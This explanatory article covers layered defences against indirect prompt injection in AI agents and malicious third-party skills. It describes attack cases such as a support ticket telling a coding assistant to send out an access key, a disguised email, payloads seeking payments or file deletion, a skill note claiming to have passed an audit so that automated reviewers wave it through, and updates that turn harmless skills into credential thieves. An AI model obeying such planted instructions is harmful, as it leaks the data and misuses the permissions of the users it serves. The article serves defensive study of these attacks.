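# Layered defences against indirect prompt injection in AI agents

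## How planted instructions reach an agent and where they can be stopped

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, calling tools and reading their results until a task is done. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as sending an email, running a command or fetching a web page. In an indirect prompt injection attack, a third party places instructions in content the agent will read, to try to make it do something its user did not ask for. The content may be a web page, an email, a file or an add-on, which here means anything a user installs to extend an agent. No known measure stops the attack reliably, and Microsoft advises developers to combine several.

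### The agent loop

The weakness lies in how an agent assembles its input. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this process for Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's machine. The program around the model, called the harness, first builds a prompt containing general instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working environment and, at the end, the user's request. The model then either gives a final answer or requests a tool call, for instance to list the files in a folder. The harness runs any requested call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One user request can set off hundreds of these rounds before the model gives its final answer.

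Each round adds new text to the prompt and keeps what was already there. A web page the agent fetched in the third round is therefore still in the prompt in the thirtieth, unless the harness has compressed the conversation because it was getting too long. All of this text is in the same context window, which is everything the model sees when it chooses its next step, whoever wrote it.

The Codex harness labels messages with roles, which rank from system through developer and user down to assistant. Bolin explains that a role indicates how much weight the content should have. Roles work only to the extent that the model has learned to respect them, and nothing in the loop itself keeps the text of a tool result from affecting the next tool call. Tool results have to be able to affect later calls, because an agent that ignored the contents of a file it read would be useless.

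### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types a message into a chatbot to get around its content restrictions or extract its hidden instructions. Research on prompt injection mostly assumed this arrangement until Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, asked what would happen if someone else wrote the malicious text. They called this "indirect prompt injection". They argued that applications that retrieve outside material blur the line between data and instructions, and compared processing retrieved text to running a stranger's code.

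Researchers showed that indirect prompt injection worked on code-completion tools, test applications they had built, and Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4. Bing Chat had a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser that could read the page the user had open. Instructions on that page affected the model even when a human visitor could not see them.

Greshake and colleagues also classified the ways an attacker can deliver an injection. The attacker can leave it on a website or in a public code repository where a search will find it, email it to an assistant that processes incoming mail, or trick users into pasting it themselves. The harms they list include data theft, fraud and injections that spread from one mailbox to the next. Indirect injection is worse than direct injection because it exploits someone else's permissions. A user who manipulates a chatbot gains access to, at most, what their own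 session can reach, while the author of a poisoned web page can use a stranger's files, accounts and passwords.

### Sources and sinks

Many planted instructions can do no damage because the agent that reads them cannot carry them out. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two terms from security engineering to explain what an attacker needs. A *source* is a way to influence the system, and a *sink* is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. An agent that can transfer money but reads only its owner's messages has a sink but no obvious source. If an agent reads hostile web pages and can only summarise them, it has a source, but the worst it can do is mislead its reader.

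A hypothetical software company gives its programmers a coding assistant that can run commands on their machines and access the web. The assistant reads support tickets, which any customer can file. It also has one third-party skill installed. A skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. A programmer asks the assistant to look into a ticket about a failed login. Below the description of the fault, the ticket contains an instruction for the assistant to send one of the company's access keys to an outside address.

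The first tool call fetches the ticket, and its text enters the context window next to the programmer's request. If the model treats the planted instructions as part of the job, a second call reads the file that holds the key and a third sends the key to the attacker. Security engineers call that last step exfiltration, which means sending private data to someone who should not have it. Each call looks normal on its own because coding assistants routinely open configuration files and contact web servers. The ticket is the source, web access is the sink, and the readable key is what the attacker wants. The skill is a second possible source, and an attacker who wrote a malicious skill would not need a ticket.

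Attackers have moved on from crude commands to ignore all previous instructions, which would probably fail against a current model. OpenAI reproduced an email that outside researchers reported in 2025. It reads like a routine follow-up about a company restructuring, and mentions in passing that the reader's assistant is authorised to submit an employee's details to a compliance system. In testing, the attack worked half the time when the user asked ChatGPT to research the day's emails. OpenAI considers spotting such a message as hard as spotting a lie, often without the context needed to judge it.

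The company compares an agent to a customer-support worker who can issue refunds. The employer expects some callers to deceive the worker, so the payment system caps the amount. Likewise, an agent's designer should ask how much a deceived agent could do.

### Where a defence can act

Between the choice of the skill and the departure of the key, the company has several chances to intervene.

| Moment in the example | What a defence can do |
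|---|---|
| The company chooses the skill | Review its instructions and scripts before installation |
| The skill loads or updates | Check that the files match the version that passed review |
| The ticket enters the context window | Filter out suspicious text, or rely on a model trained to resist it |
| The model decides on its next step | Keep the ticket's text from steering the plan |
| The model requests a tool call | Test the call against fixed rules and the agent's permissions |
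| The harness is about to run a risky call | Ask a person or a second model for approval |
| A request leaves the machine | Refuse any address that is not on a list of permitted ones |

Each of these measures stops only some attacks. Even a perfect review of the skill would not stop an attack in the ticket. A limit on outgoing addresses would keep the key inside the company, but it would not stop the assistant from deleting files if the ticket told it to. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, states the general point as a theorem. Chu divides agent systems into seven layers, from the underlying model through memory and tool execution to the surrounding ecosystem and its governance, and argues that a control at one layer cannot detect an attack localised at another. The theorem depends a good deal on how Chu defines the layers, with trust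 boundaries that do not overlap. The attack in the ticket, however, has to get through the model, a tool call and the network to succeed, so a defence at any of these could stop it.

### Deterministic and probabilistic controls

The defences also differ in the kind of assurance they give. A deterministic control applies a fixed rule that gives the same answer however the text is worded. For example, a network that blocks every address outside the company also blocks the attacker's address. A probabilistic control relies on a model or classifier that is sometimes wrong. Training a model to resist injections is a probabilistic defence. Microsoft (2025) describes using both kinds. Its probabilistic defences include a detector called Prompt Shields and a technique called Spotlighting, which sets untrusted input apart from the rest of the prompt. Its deterministic defences block known methods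 of exfiltration.

The software developer Simon Willison has argued that a filter which catches 99% of attacks is effectively worthless, because an attacker will look for the remaining 1% and needs to succeed only once. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, and with 500 attempts it would exceed 99%. Real attempts are not independent, so an attacker who learns from each failure will do better than this, while one who keeps sending the same text may never get through.

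A filter cannot guarantee protection, but "worthless" seems too strong a word for one that has other defences behind it. In most of the cases OpenAI knows of, attacks on ChatGPT fail because the trained model refuses, which leaves fewer attempts for the remaining defences to handle.

Fixed rules can give one, but only for the cases their designers thought of. If the company lets its assistant post to a public code-hosting site, the rule that permits ordinary posts will also permit a post containing the key. A rule strict enough to prevent this may also stop the programmers from doing their work. Microsoft tells developers to design their systems assuming that some attacks will succeed. Gavish (2026) similarly writes in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that this is not a technical problem one solves and moves on from.

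### Attacks outside the laboratory

People plant such instructions on the public web, but rarely, and few of those researchers have found aim at theft. The most detailed count comes from *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026). Working with Giancarlo Pellegrino, they searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl, for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. They added some results from two search engines for internet-connected machines, then checked the matches, partly by hand, to remove tutorials and news articles that merely quote such phrases. Of 31,206 matches, 15,387 were real injections, on 11,722 pages. Within Common Crawl alone, the rate was roughly one page in 120,000.

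Site operators placed about 80% of these texts, and most are not attacks in the ordinary sense. More than half of the injections, 8,469, are instructions to produce garbage. Thousands of others are objections to the reuse of personal or copyrighted material, or attempts to expose automated visitors, for example by instructing any AI that fills in a form to include a particular word. Khodayari and colleagues found only 13 attempts to extract data, 9 of which sought only the system's hidden instructions. The wording is repetitive, with 54 templates accounting for 95% of the total.

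Google published a similar search of Common Crawl in April 2026. Its researchers looked for known phrases, had the company's Gemini model classify the intent of each candidate, and reviewed the results by hand. They found pranks, attempts to get a business recommended over its rivals, notices meant to keep AI agents away, and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. Cases in the malicious categories rose 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google gave no absolute number, so the increase could be from a very small base.

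In the same month, the security company Forcepoint published Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, which analyses ten injections from ten live websites. One is meant to make an agent with payment access send $5,000 through PayPal, another to obtain an API key (a credential that lets one program use another), and a third to make an agent delete files. Others are meant to produce a poem about corn or the word "cows". Sewani concludes that attackers are actively using the technique and that the templates some sites share suggest organised tooling. Google's researchers looked at similar material and mostly saw individual site owners running experiments or playing pranks. Ten cases are too few to settle which reading is right, and Sewani reports no agent that carried out the instructions.

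Khodayari and colleagues tested whether models comply with planted instructions. They gave 13 models 100 of the pages they had found, each in four formats, and asked for a summary. When the page was plain text, the models followed the planted instruction in 3.9% of runs, and the small models did so in 8%. When the page kept its HTML code, the rate fell to 1.1%, probably because the code shows that the passage was hidden from human readers. HTML pages are also long, and a fifth of those runs ended in an error, which explains some of the drop. In six runs, a model pointed out the injection and followed it anyway. The test covered only summaries, so it doesn't measure how often an agent with tools would take harmful actions.

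Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), published in July, draws on prompts to working AI systems that the security company's products inspect. The share flagged as malicious stayed about level for short prompts, but for long ones it rose roughly fivefold between March and May 2026, to nearly 1% of observed prompts. Check Point Research takes this as a sign that indirect injection is becoming a practical threat, since long prompts tend to contain documents, web pages and tool output. That is plausible, but a user's own attempt to break a model's rules can also be long, and a detector may raise more false alarms on long documents.

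The web searches probably undercount attacks, especially the more dangerous ones. All three looked for stock phrases, which an email like the one OpenAI reproduced does not have to contain. They also covered only content that a crawler or scanner can reach, which excludes a company's private support tickets.

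## Reviewing add-ons before they are installed

In the coding assistant example, the support ticket and the third-party skill both put an outsider's text into the context window, but the model has more reason to obey the skill. A ticket arrives as the result of a tool call, and a well-trained model should treat it as information about a fault. An agent loads a skill to follow its instructions. In *ClawHub Security Signals*, Koc, Erichsen and colleagues describe an installed skill as part of the agent's "effective program". The agent keeps a short description of each skill available and loads the full text when a task seems to need it.

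Other add-ons work similarly. A plugin is an installable package that can bundle skills, scripts and tool connections. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. It supplies a description of each tool, which agents may also treat as instructions.

An add-on usually gets all of the agent's permissions. In OpenClaw, a personal AI agent, these include access to the command line, the user's files and stored passwords, and the ability to send email and chat messages, according to the security company Snyk (2026). Users grant all of them in one step. In *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the difference between what users approve and what a skill does the "consent gap". Running skills in a sandbox can narrow this gap, but OpenClaw did not do so by default in February 2026.

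A detector that looks for instructions in a web page is of little use against a bad skill, because every skill consists of instructions. A reviewer has to judge whether those instructions serve the skill's stated purpose.

### Harmful code and harmful wording

Some malicious add-ons deliver ordinary malware. A skill may contain or download a program that steals passwords, which would do the same damage if a person ran it by hand. Others steer the agent by their wording alone, so a tool that inspects code would find nothing wrong with them. Liu and colleagues give the example of a skill containing a request that the agent include a summary of the user's login keys in its reply.

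It is unclear which kind is more common. Snyk's staff confirmed 76 malicious skills in February 2026. All of them contained malicious code patterns, and 91% also contained manipulative instructions. In October, VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) reported on 6,637 malicious skills, 62% of which had no malicious code, only plain-language instructions in the documentation. (VirusTotal is a service that checks files for malware.)

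Attackers may have changed their methods between February and October, but the definitions probably differ too. A skill's documentation can include a command that downloads a program, which an analyst could class as code or as text. VirusTotal's total also includes skills with purposes other than theft. One looks up World Health Organization statistics and contains an instruction to report malaria incidence in Nigeria as zero, whatever the data show.

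### What each step of a review can detect

A marketplace can check an add-on in several ways. ClawHub, the marketplace for OpenClaw skills, now uses most of them.

Checking a publisher's identity takes little effort and can slow the mass production of malicious skills. In early February 2026, anyone with a week-old account on the code-hosting site GitHub could publish on ClawHub, and Snyk traced more than 40 malicious skills with the same pattern to a single user. An identity check does not help when the attacker has stolen a real developer's account. In a campaign that began in July 2026, an attacker published fake "improved" copies of popular skills that installed a Windows trojan. ThreatRoundup's *Fake 'Improved' Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026) reports that the company AIR Security found 487 public repositories carrying the malware on 26 November. The attacker had used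 a stolen access token to alter 20 of them, which belonged to real developers.

An add-on's popularity is poor evidence of who published it. AIR Security built a harmless fake skill that inherited all the stars (GitHub's equivalent of likes) of a marketplace repository. The skill passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and the company told Constantin (2026, *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner*) that it had reached 26,000 agents.

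Signature scanning compares an add-on's files with malware that antivirus companies already know. VirusTotal combines the results of about seventy antivirus engines and services that rate web addresses. Signature scanning works well against reused malware, but new malware may not have a signature yet, and signatures can't be used to determine whether a paragraph of English is harmful.

Static analysis checks an add-on's code and text without running it. It uses fixed rules to find patterns such as a command that runs a downloaded file or a script that reads stored passwords, but many legitimate skills contain the same patterns. Alfred and Bob (2026), in *Skills are the new npm install, so we scanned ours*, describe a test at a small firm, Workloft. They ran SkillSpector, an open-source scanner from NVIDIA, on 107 skills, plugins and configuration sets, with its optional language model switched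 off. They read all 276 serious findings and found 7 accurate warnings, 269 false alarms and no malicious add-ons. Some of the false alarms came from skills that quote an attack to warn the agent about it. SkillSpector did block 9 of the 10 malicious skills they had written for the test.

False alarms are a bigger problem when malicious skills are rare. Suppose that 100 of 30,000 skills are malicious, and that a scanner detects 90% of those but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. It will raise 90 correct alarms and 1,495 false ones, so about 94% of its alarms will be false. Reviewers who see mostly false alarms every day may stop reading the reports carefully.

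A language model can read a skill's instructions and compare them with its stated purpose. In February 2026 VirusTotal (2026) began using Google's Gemini 3 Flash to read whole OpenClaw skills, including scripts, and summarise what they do. Liu and colleagues tested the effect of adding a language model to fixed rules, using 200 skills that two security researchers had labelled by hand. Fixed rules alone found 91.2% of the skills with a weakness, but 28.6% of the skills they flagged had none. Adding language-model analysis reduced the share of flags that were wrong to 13.3%, but it also reduced the share of skills with a weakness that were found to 82.5%.

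Reviewing add-ons with a model is difficult because the model reads text the attacker wrote, which can include an excuse. VirusTotal found a skill with a note telling automated reviewers that an audit had already found it safe. That note is crude, but legitimate skills also need to include explanations. Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes a script in Anthropic's official skills for office documents that loads code in a way typical of malware, probably to get around a restriction in the company's own sandbox. Cisco's scanner read the explanation in the file and rated the risk low to medium. The scanner would have had little basis for distinguishing a false explanation from this true one.

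Human reviewers can catch more malicious add-ons than one might expect, because most attackers don't hide their instructions. VirusTotal found that the harmful instruction was invisible or out of sight to someone looking at the page in only 90 of 6,637 malicious skills (1.4%, which it calls a lower bound). It advises reviewers to read the raw file to the end, since a formatted page can leave out text that the agent will receive.

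Time is the obstacle to reviewing skills by hand. The two researchers who labelled 200 skills for Liu and colleagues spent 15 to 30 minutes on each and initially disagreed about 34 of them. ClawHub listed 67,453 skills at the end of May 2026, so reading each one once at that pace would take about 17,000 to 34,000 hours.

Review also has to continue after publication, because antivirus companies learn of new malware and scanners improve. Alfred and Bob repeat their scan every night and receive alerts only about findings nobody has looked at yet. A marketplace can take down a bad skill it discovers later, but that doesn't remove it from the computers of people who installed it, and copies survive elsewhere. Of the 487 repositories AIR Security counted, 413 were forks (GitHub users' copies of other users' projects) that were still online after the attacker's original account had gone. Add-ons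 that change after review need a different kind of check that examines what actually runs.

### ClawHub in 2026

ClawHub began the year with almost no review of submitted skills. Daily submissions rose from under 50 in mid-January to over 500 in early February, by Snyk's count. Koi Security audited 2,857 ClawHub skills and found 341 malicious ones, a figure it raised to 824 as the marketplace grew. Bitdefender classed about 17% of the skills it had analysed from OpenClaw's first weeks as malicious.

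On 7 February OpenClaw announced that VirusTotal would scan every skill on ClawHub. Penligent's *OpenClaw + VirusTotal* describes the procedure. ClawHub computes a hash of the package (a short fingerprint of its contents) and looks it up in VirusTotal's records. If VirusTotal has never received the package, ClawHub uploads it for analysis. ClawHub can then approve benign skills automatically, put warnings on suspicious ones and block malicious ones. By the end of May ClawHub had also added static analysis, SkillSpector and ClawScan, in which a language model, nearly always OpenAI's GPT-5.5, gives a verdict based on the scanners' results and information about the skill's origin.

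Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined ClawHub between February and May and found five malicious skills that users could still download. Two of them installed programs that steal data from Macs, following a pattern that Koi Security had already documented in more than 300 skills. A third was too large for scanners to examine properly. The other two were designed to make money from the agent's decisions. One posed as a financial adviser and recommended products through links that earned its publisher a commission. The other got agents to pool cryptocurrency for the launch of a new token, so that its operator could buy in first at the lowest price.

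The security company JFrog publicly described the oversized skill in March, but it was still available in mid-May, which shows poor follow-up as well as poor detection. The commission scheme is harder to deal with because its links work normally, and a reviewer would have to realise that the advice was an advertisement. OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so the five cases cannot show how often ClawHub's review failed.

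Koc and colleagues, who work at the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, published the scanners' results for all 67,453 skills public on 31 May. ClawScan rated 61.9% of them clean, 37.8% suspicious and 0.3% malicious. A suspicious rating means that a user should inspect the skill before trusting it. ClawScan rated a remote-control skill for Roku televisions suspicious because it could take commands through barely documented channels, even though a known OpenClaw maintainer had written it.

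The three scanners rarely agreed. Of the 35,600 skills that at least one of them flagged, 81.9% were flagged by only one scanner and just 468 by all three. Much of the mismatch comes from SkillSpector, which flagged nearly half of all skills, while VirusTotal and the static rules each flagged less than 8%.

Koc and colleagues conclude that the scanners detect different things, and that a marketplace relying on one of them will miss whatever that scanner misses. Part of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 malicious skills and SkillSpector only 6.8%, but SkillSpector had no result for 192 of the 206 and flagged the other 14. The low figure comes from missing scans, so it cannot show how well SkillSpector detects malware. The verdicts themselves come from a language model, and Koc and colleagues warn against treating them as the truth.

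Deliberate attacks test scanners more directly. Trail of Bits got malicious test skills past ClawHub's scanners, Cisco's, and all three that serve skills.sh, a marketplace run by the software company Vercel. Most of these skills took under an hour to devise. Trail of Bits points out that an attacker can keep running a published scanner and adjusting the skill until it passes. Criminals have also got malicious skills past scanners. Zahn reports in *Fake Claude Code skills install a Windows password stealer* that one of the fake "improved" skills was still listed on skills.sh in November 2026 after passing three security scans.

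Even a good benchmark score may not mean much. In a separate comparison of detectors, Liu (2026) found that the best scanner built for skills caught 98.4% of code-injection attacks but did very badly on attacks that work through instructions. When the comparison used only malicious skills collected from real marketplaces, VirusTotal moved from near the bottom of the ranking to the top. But 81% of those skills came from two accounts, so a scanner could do well by recognising a single campaign.

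### Why the totals differ

Several later counts cover more than ClawHub or use other definitions. Expert Insights' *Thousands Of Malicious Skills Are Hiding In AI Agent Marketplaces, ESET Warns* (2026) reports that the security company ESET analysed about 900,000 skills in the first half of 2026 and considered about 25,000 suspicious and more than 3,000 malicious. In November, Pogorelec's *Over 575 malicious OpenClaw skills delivered malware to Windows and macOS* (2026) reported a count by another security company, Acronis.

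| Who counted | Sample | Malicious | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security, February 2026 | 2,857 skills on ClawHub | 341 (11.9%) | Audit during the first wave of attacks |
| Snyk, February 2026 | 3,984 skills from ClawHub and skills.sh | 76 (1.9%) | Confirmation by a person |
| Koc and colleagues, May 2026 | 67,453 skills on ClawHub | 206 (0.3%) | Automated verdict |
| ESET, first half of 2026 | About 900,000 skills | Over 3,000 (0.3%) | ESET's own analysis |
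| VirusTotal, October 2026 | 35,878 skills submitted to it | 6,637 (18.5%) | Automated analysis |

Koi Security and Snyk looked at the same marketplace within weeks of each other, but Koi's rate of malicious skills is six times as high. Snyk counted only skills that a person had confirmed as malicious, and its staff reviewed hundreds out of nearly 4,000, so its count of 76 is a minimum. Copies also distort these percentages. Snyk counts a malicious skill again each time someone republishes it under a new name or account, so one attacker who republishes often can raise the total considerably.

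By the end of May, ClawHub had about 24 times as many skills as Koi had audited. It had also removed or labelled the skills from the early campaigns and was screening new ones. These changes would probably lower the malicious share even if attackers were as active as before. Koc and colleagues say they are not estimating how common malicious skills are.

VirusTotal's 18.5% comes from skills that people and companies sent in. They probably suspected some of them already, so the figure is not a rate for any marketplace.

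### Weak skills and malicious skills

The most alarming percentages in circulation mostly measure vulnerable skills, which have a flaw that someone could exploit or more access than they need, rather than malicious skills, whose authors intend harm. The author of a vulnerable skill may be honest.

The best-documented survey is by Liu and colleagues. In December 2025, about two months after Anthropic introduced skills, they collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces, skills.rest and skillsmp.com. They removed duplicates, very short files, non-English skills and skills whose source had disappeared, which left 31,132. Fixed rules and ready-made text classifiers picked out candidates, and a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, made the final decision on each.

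Liu and colleagues found at least one weakness in 26.1% of the skills, and they estimate that the true share is between 23% and 30%. They define a weakness broadly, including deliberate malware, careless code and patterns that could be dangerous in the wrong hands, because their method cannot reliably tell these apart. For example, a skill counts if it installs other software without specifying a fixed version, which is poor practice but very common. Tools for security testing had the highest rate, 67.4%, largely because they are designed to break into systems. Only 5.2% of all skills had a pattern that Liu and colleagues consider a strong sign of malice. That figure also comes from automated matching, and no one confirmed the intent.

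The 5.2% figure could also be too low. The sources of 7,353 skills (17.3% of those first collected) were no longer available by the time of the analysis, and malicious skills are more likely than others to disappear.

Snyk's ToxicSkills study found security flaws in 1,467 skills, or 36.82% of its sample, counting flaws of any severity, including passwords that an author forgot to delete. The headline has caused confusion by giving these figures as "Prompt Injection in 36%" and 1,467 malicious payloads. Snyk's own breakdown puts prompt injection at 2.6% of ClawHub skills. The formal version of the study, by Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, is more careful and leads with the 76 confirmed payloads and the 13.4% of skills that had at least one critical problem.

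Weak skills still matter for prompt injection, because even a skill written in good faith can bring in malicious text. Snyk found that 17.7% of ClawHub skills fetch content from third parties, such as web pages or social media posts, and each of these skills gives outsiders a way to influence the agent.

### Open marketplaces and company catalogues

Trail of Bits advises organisations to avoid public marketplaces for any agent that handles sensitive material. It recommends a private catalogue, in which the organisation decides who may add skills and where they may come from. Anthropic supports this with plugins that an organisation manages for its own staff. The hypothetical software company could use such a catalogue with little effort. If its programmers need 40 skills, one person could review each for half an hour and finish in 20 hours. ClawHub receives hundreds of submissions a day,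 which is too many to review this way.

Snyk's figures suggest that selection helps, though they probably overstate how much. Snyk's detectors found no prompt injection, malicious code or suspicious downloads among the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh. Across ClawHub, they found these in 2.6%, 5.3% and 10.9% of skills respectively. But Snyk had tuned the detectors to avoid false alarms on widely used, legitimate skills, so the zero result is partly a product of that tuning.

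A company that runs an add-on marketplace may check the add-ons for only some of its customers. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) reports that Anthropic opened its marketplace in February to companies on its Team plan, which is for groups of 2 to 150 people. In August, Anthropic began scanning add-ons for malicious code, but only for customers on its Enterprise plan, which requires at least 20 seats. It tells everyone else to read the code themselves, although a ten-person firm is the kind of customer least likely to have someone who can do that.

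Open marketplaces have advantages over private catalogues. Anyone who has automated a tedious task can share the method the same day, without persuading a company to list it. Outsiders can also inspect the add-ons. ClawHub's skills were public, so Koi Security, Snyk, JFrog and Unit 42 could all examine them, and their reports led to the scanning and to many of the removals. The OpenClaw Foundation has since released the text of its 67,453 skills, with secrets removed, along with each scanner's results, so that other researchers can build better detectors. A private catalogue gives outsiders nothing comparable to study, so its reviewers' mistakes may go unnoticed for longer.

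Early users bear the risk, because they may install a malicious skill before any researcher has looked at it. Companies can avoid most of that risk and keep some of the benefit by using the public marketplace only to find skills, then copying the ones they have read into their own catalogue. A skill that passes review can still fetch a hostile web page. In Snyk's sample, 9% of the popular skills retrieve content from third parties.

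## Checking that what runs is what was reviewed

A review covers only the files the reviewer read. Suppose someone at the software company reads the third-party skill on Monday and approves it. On Tuesday the skill's author, or someone who has taken over the author's account, rewrites a line of the instructions. On Wednesday a programmer's assistant loads the newest version. Nobody at the company has read the new line, but the assistant will probably follow it as readily as the rest.

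To close this gap, the company needs an exact record of what it approved on Monday and a program that compares the skill with that record on Wednesday. The comparison is a deterministic control because it only checks whether two sets of files are identical. Developers created most of these methods for ordinary software long before agents existed.

### What each record proves

A hash is a short string of fixed length computed from data of any size. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 256 bits, usually displayed as 64 characters. Changing one comma in a skill changes its hash completely, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. If Wednesday's hash equals Monday's, the company can treat the two copies as identical. The match does not show who wrote the skill or whether Monday's version was safe.

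The hash has to cover the skill's scripts as well as its instructions, and the company must keep its record of the hash where the skill's author cannot change it. A hash posted beside the skill in the author's own repository would be of little use, since anyone who can replace the skill there can also replace the hash. It is safer for the assistant to compare hashes each time the skill loads than only at installation, because another program on the machine could alter the files afterwards.

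A digital signature ties files to a publisher. The publisher signs the skill's hash with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. A valid signature proves that someone who held the private key signed exactly these files, so the check fails if an outsider without the key alters the skill afterwards. The check still succeeds if the author, or a thief who has stolen the key, changes the skill and signs the new version. The company therefore cannot use a signature alone to confirm that it is getting the version it reviewed.

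Pinning fixes an installation to one exact version, and its strength depends on how the pin identifies that version. A version number is only a label and does not identify the exact files to install. Until July 2026, the Python Package Index (PyPI), the main public source of Python software, accepted new files for releases of any age. Someone with a stolen publishing credential could have added a malicious file to a release that people had trusted for years, and an installation pinned to that version number might have picked it up. According to PyPI's *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026), no attack is known to have used this gap.

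Pinning to a hash avoids this weakness. Most add-ons come from repositories managed with Git, a program that records a project's history as a series of snapshots called commits. Each commit has its own hash, usually 40 characters long, that depends on every file in the snapshot. Developers can also attach a readable label, or tag, to a commit, but they can later move the tag to another one. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) therefore recommends commit hashes over tags.

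Pinning a skill does not pin the packages it installs. The skill might contain a script that downloads a Python package, which in turn needs ten others. A lockfile lists every package in that chain with its exact version and hash, so the installer can reject any file that differs from those used to create the list. PyPI warns that a list of only names and version numbers, such as the output of the common command "pip freeze", is not a lockfile because it has no hashes. Even with a proper lockfile, the files may never have been reviewed, and a developer who creates one while a package is compromised will lock in the malware.

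Reviewers often read the code in a public repository, but users install a built package, which may not match that code. A provenance record is a signed statement of who built the package, from which source and by which process. It can expose a package that an attacker built on their own machine and uploaded under a trusted name.

Checking a package's provenance, the record of where and how it was built, cannot expose an attacker who has got inside the genuine release process. In 2026 an attacker published 84 malicious packages under the identity of TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries. SLSA (2026), the project behind a widely used provenance standard, explains that the packages carried records naming the correct repository and release workflow. Anyone who checked their origin would have found nothing wrong, because the attacker had run malicious code within that workflow and stolen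 the temporary credential it used for publishing.

### Updates to an approved add-on

An update is the simplest way for an add-on to change after review. Zenity, a company that sells security for agents, found attackers using this method on Vercel's marketplace, skills.sh. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*, published in August 2026, reports that the attackers copied existing skills under similar names. The copies were harmless at first. Once the copies had enough installations, the attackers added instructions for the agent to gather passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and send them away.

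One family of these skills showed more than 1.7 million installations. That figure counts installations rather than people, so it does not measure the number of victims. Some installations presumably date from when the skills were still harmless, and people who installed them then were at risk only if their copies later updated.

The attack lasted at least three weeks, a long time by the standards of ordinary software. The skills were already trending on skills.sh on 11 July and still trending on 1 August, when Zenity's researchers came across them. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* contrasts this with two other attempts by the same attacker, which defenders spotted within two hours. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report, according to The Next Web's *Malicious AI ‘skills’ turned agents into credential thieves, at scale*, but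 people who had installed them had to delete their own copies.

A company that had reviewed one of the early copies and pinned its hash would have kept the harmless version. But it would still have been relying on an impostor's skill, and the next routine update would have been dangerous unless someone read the changes. With pinning, someone has to decide whether to accept each update, which helps only if they review it carefully. Reading the differences between two versions usually takes much less time than rereading the whole skill.

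### Repositories that change hands

Many marketplaces store a link to an add-on's repository instead of a copy of the add-on. The repository can get a new owner through a sale, a stolen password, or a stranger registering an account name that the first owner gave up. The link can stay the same through all of these, so users still see the name and address they know.

AIR's *Plugin4Shell* cites an earlier study in which the company reported 925 hijacked skills, affecting 134,000 agents. The hijacking consisted of taking over the repositories behind skills already in use, so nobody had to publish a new skill or persuade anyone to install it. AIR sells tools for checking add-ons and runs its own marketplace, so it benefits when open marketplaces look dangerous. The affected agents also did not necessarily carry out harmful instructions.

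A commit hash protects against a new owner of the repository as well as the old one. The new owner can add commits but cannot create a different snapshot with the hash that the company recorded on Monday. If the new owner deletes the old snapshot, the installation fails rather than installing unreviewed files. A company can avoid this failure by keeping its own copy of the reviewed files.

### Text fetched while the skill runs

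A skill's effect can also change while its files stay the same. AIR demonstrated this in June 2026 with the harmless test skill that passed scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA. The skill referred the agent to a documentation page on an outside site that AIR controlled, and AIR replaced the page's content after the scanners had approved the skill. Constantin reports that the new content collected only the user's email address.

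The skill's files had not changed between Monday and Wednesday, so checking a hash, signature or lockfile would not have revealed anything unusual. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, traced the skill on GitHub and found its main file still available there in September. He also points out that an honest author might write much the same instructions for a new product whose documentation changes often. Only the documentation address was wrong, and to notice that, a reviewer would have had to know where the real product kept its documentation.

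AIR's claim that the skill reached about 26,000 agents is harder to check. The Hacker News (2026) advises scepticism because the number comes from AIR alone, and AIR published it while launching its marketplace. The demonstration does not depend on the number.

Reviewers can treat every outside address in a skill as part of the skill. If the page at an address rarely changes, they can copy its text into the reviewed folder, where a hash covers it, and have the agent read the copy. The copy will go out of date, however, and some skills are useful because they fetch live information. A company would lose a lot by refusing every such skill. For those it allows, it has to rely on defences that act on the fetched text or limit the addresses an agent can reach.

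### Tool descriptions that change after approval

The company may have no files to compare for an MCP server, because the server can run on someone else's computer and send its tool descriptions to the agent over the network.

In April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs pointed out that a server could give a tool a harmless description when the user approved it and change the description later. Many programs asked for approval only once and did not tell the user about the change. An attacker could therefore wait until people trusted the server, then add instructions to the description, such as an instruction to include the contents of a private file in the next request.

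Invariant Labs recommended pinning the tool descriptions. When the user approves a tool, the program that connects to the server stores a hash of the tool's description. It computes the hash again whenever the server sends its list of tools. If the hash has changed, the program disables the tool, shows the user the new wording and asks for approval again. The hash should also cover the tool's name and the explanations of its input fields, since the model reads those too.

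Legitimate servers also change their descriptions, to correct mistakes or add features, and the protocol lets them announce such changes while running. People who are often asked to approve harmless edits may start approving without reading. The program can make this less likely by showing only the words that have changed.

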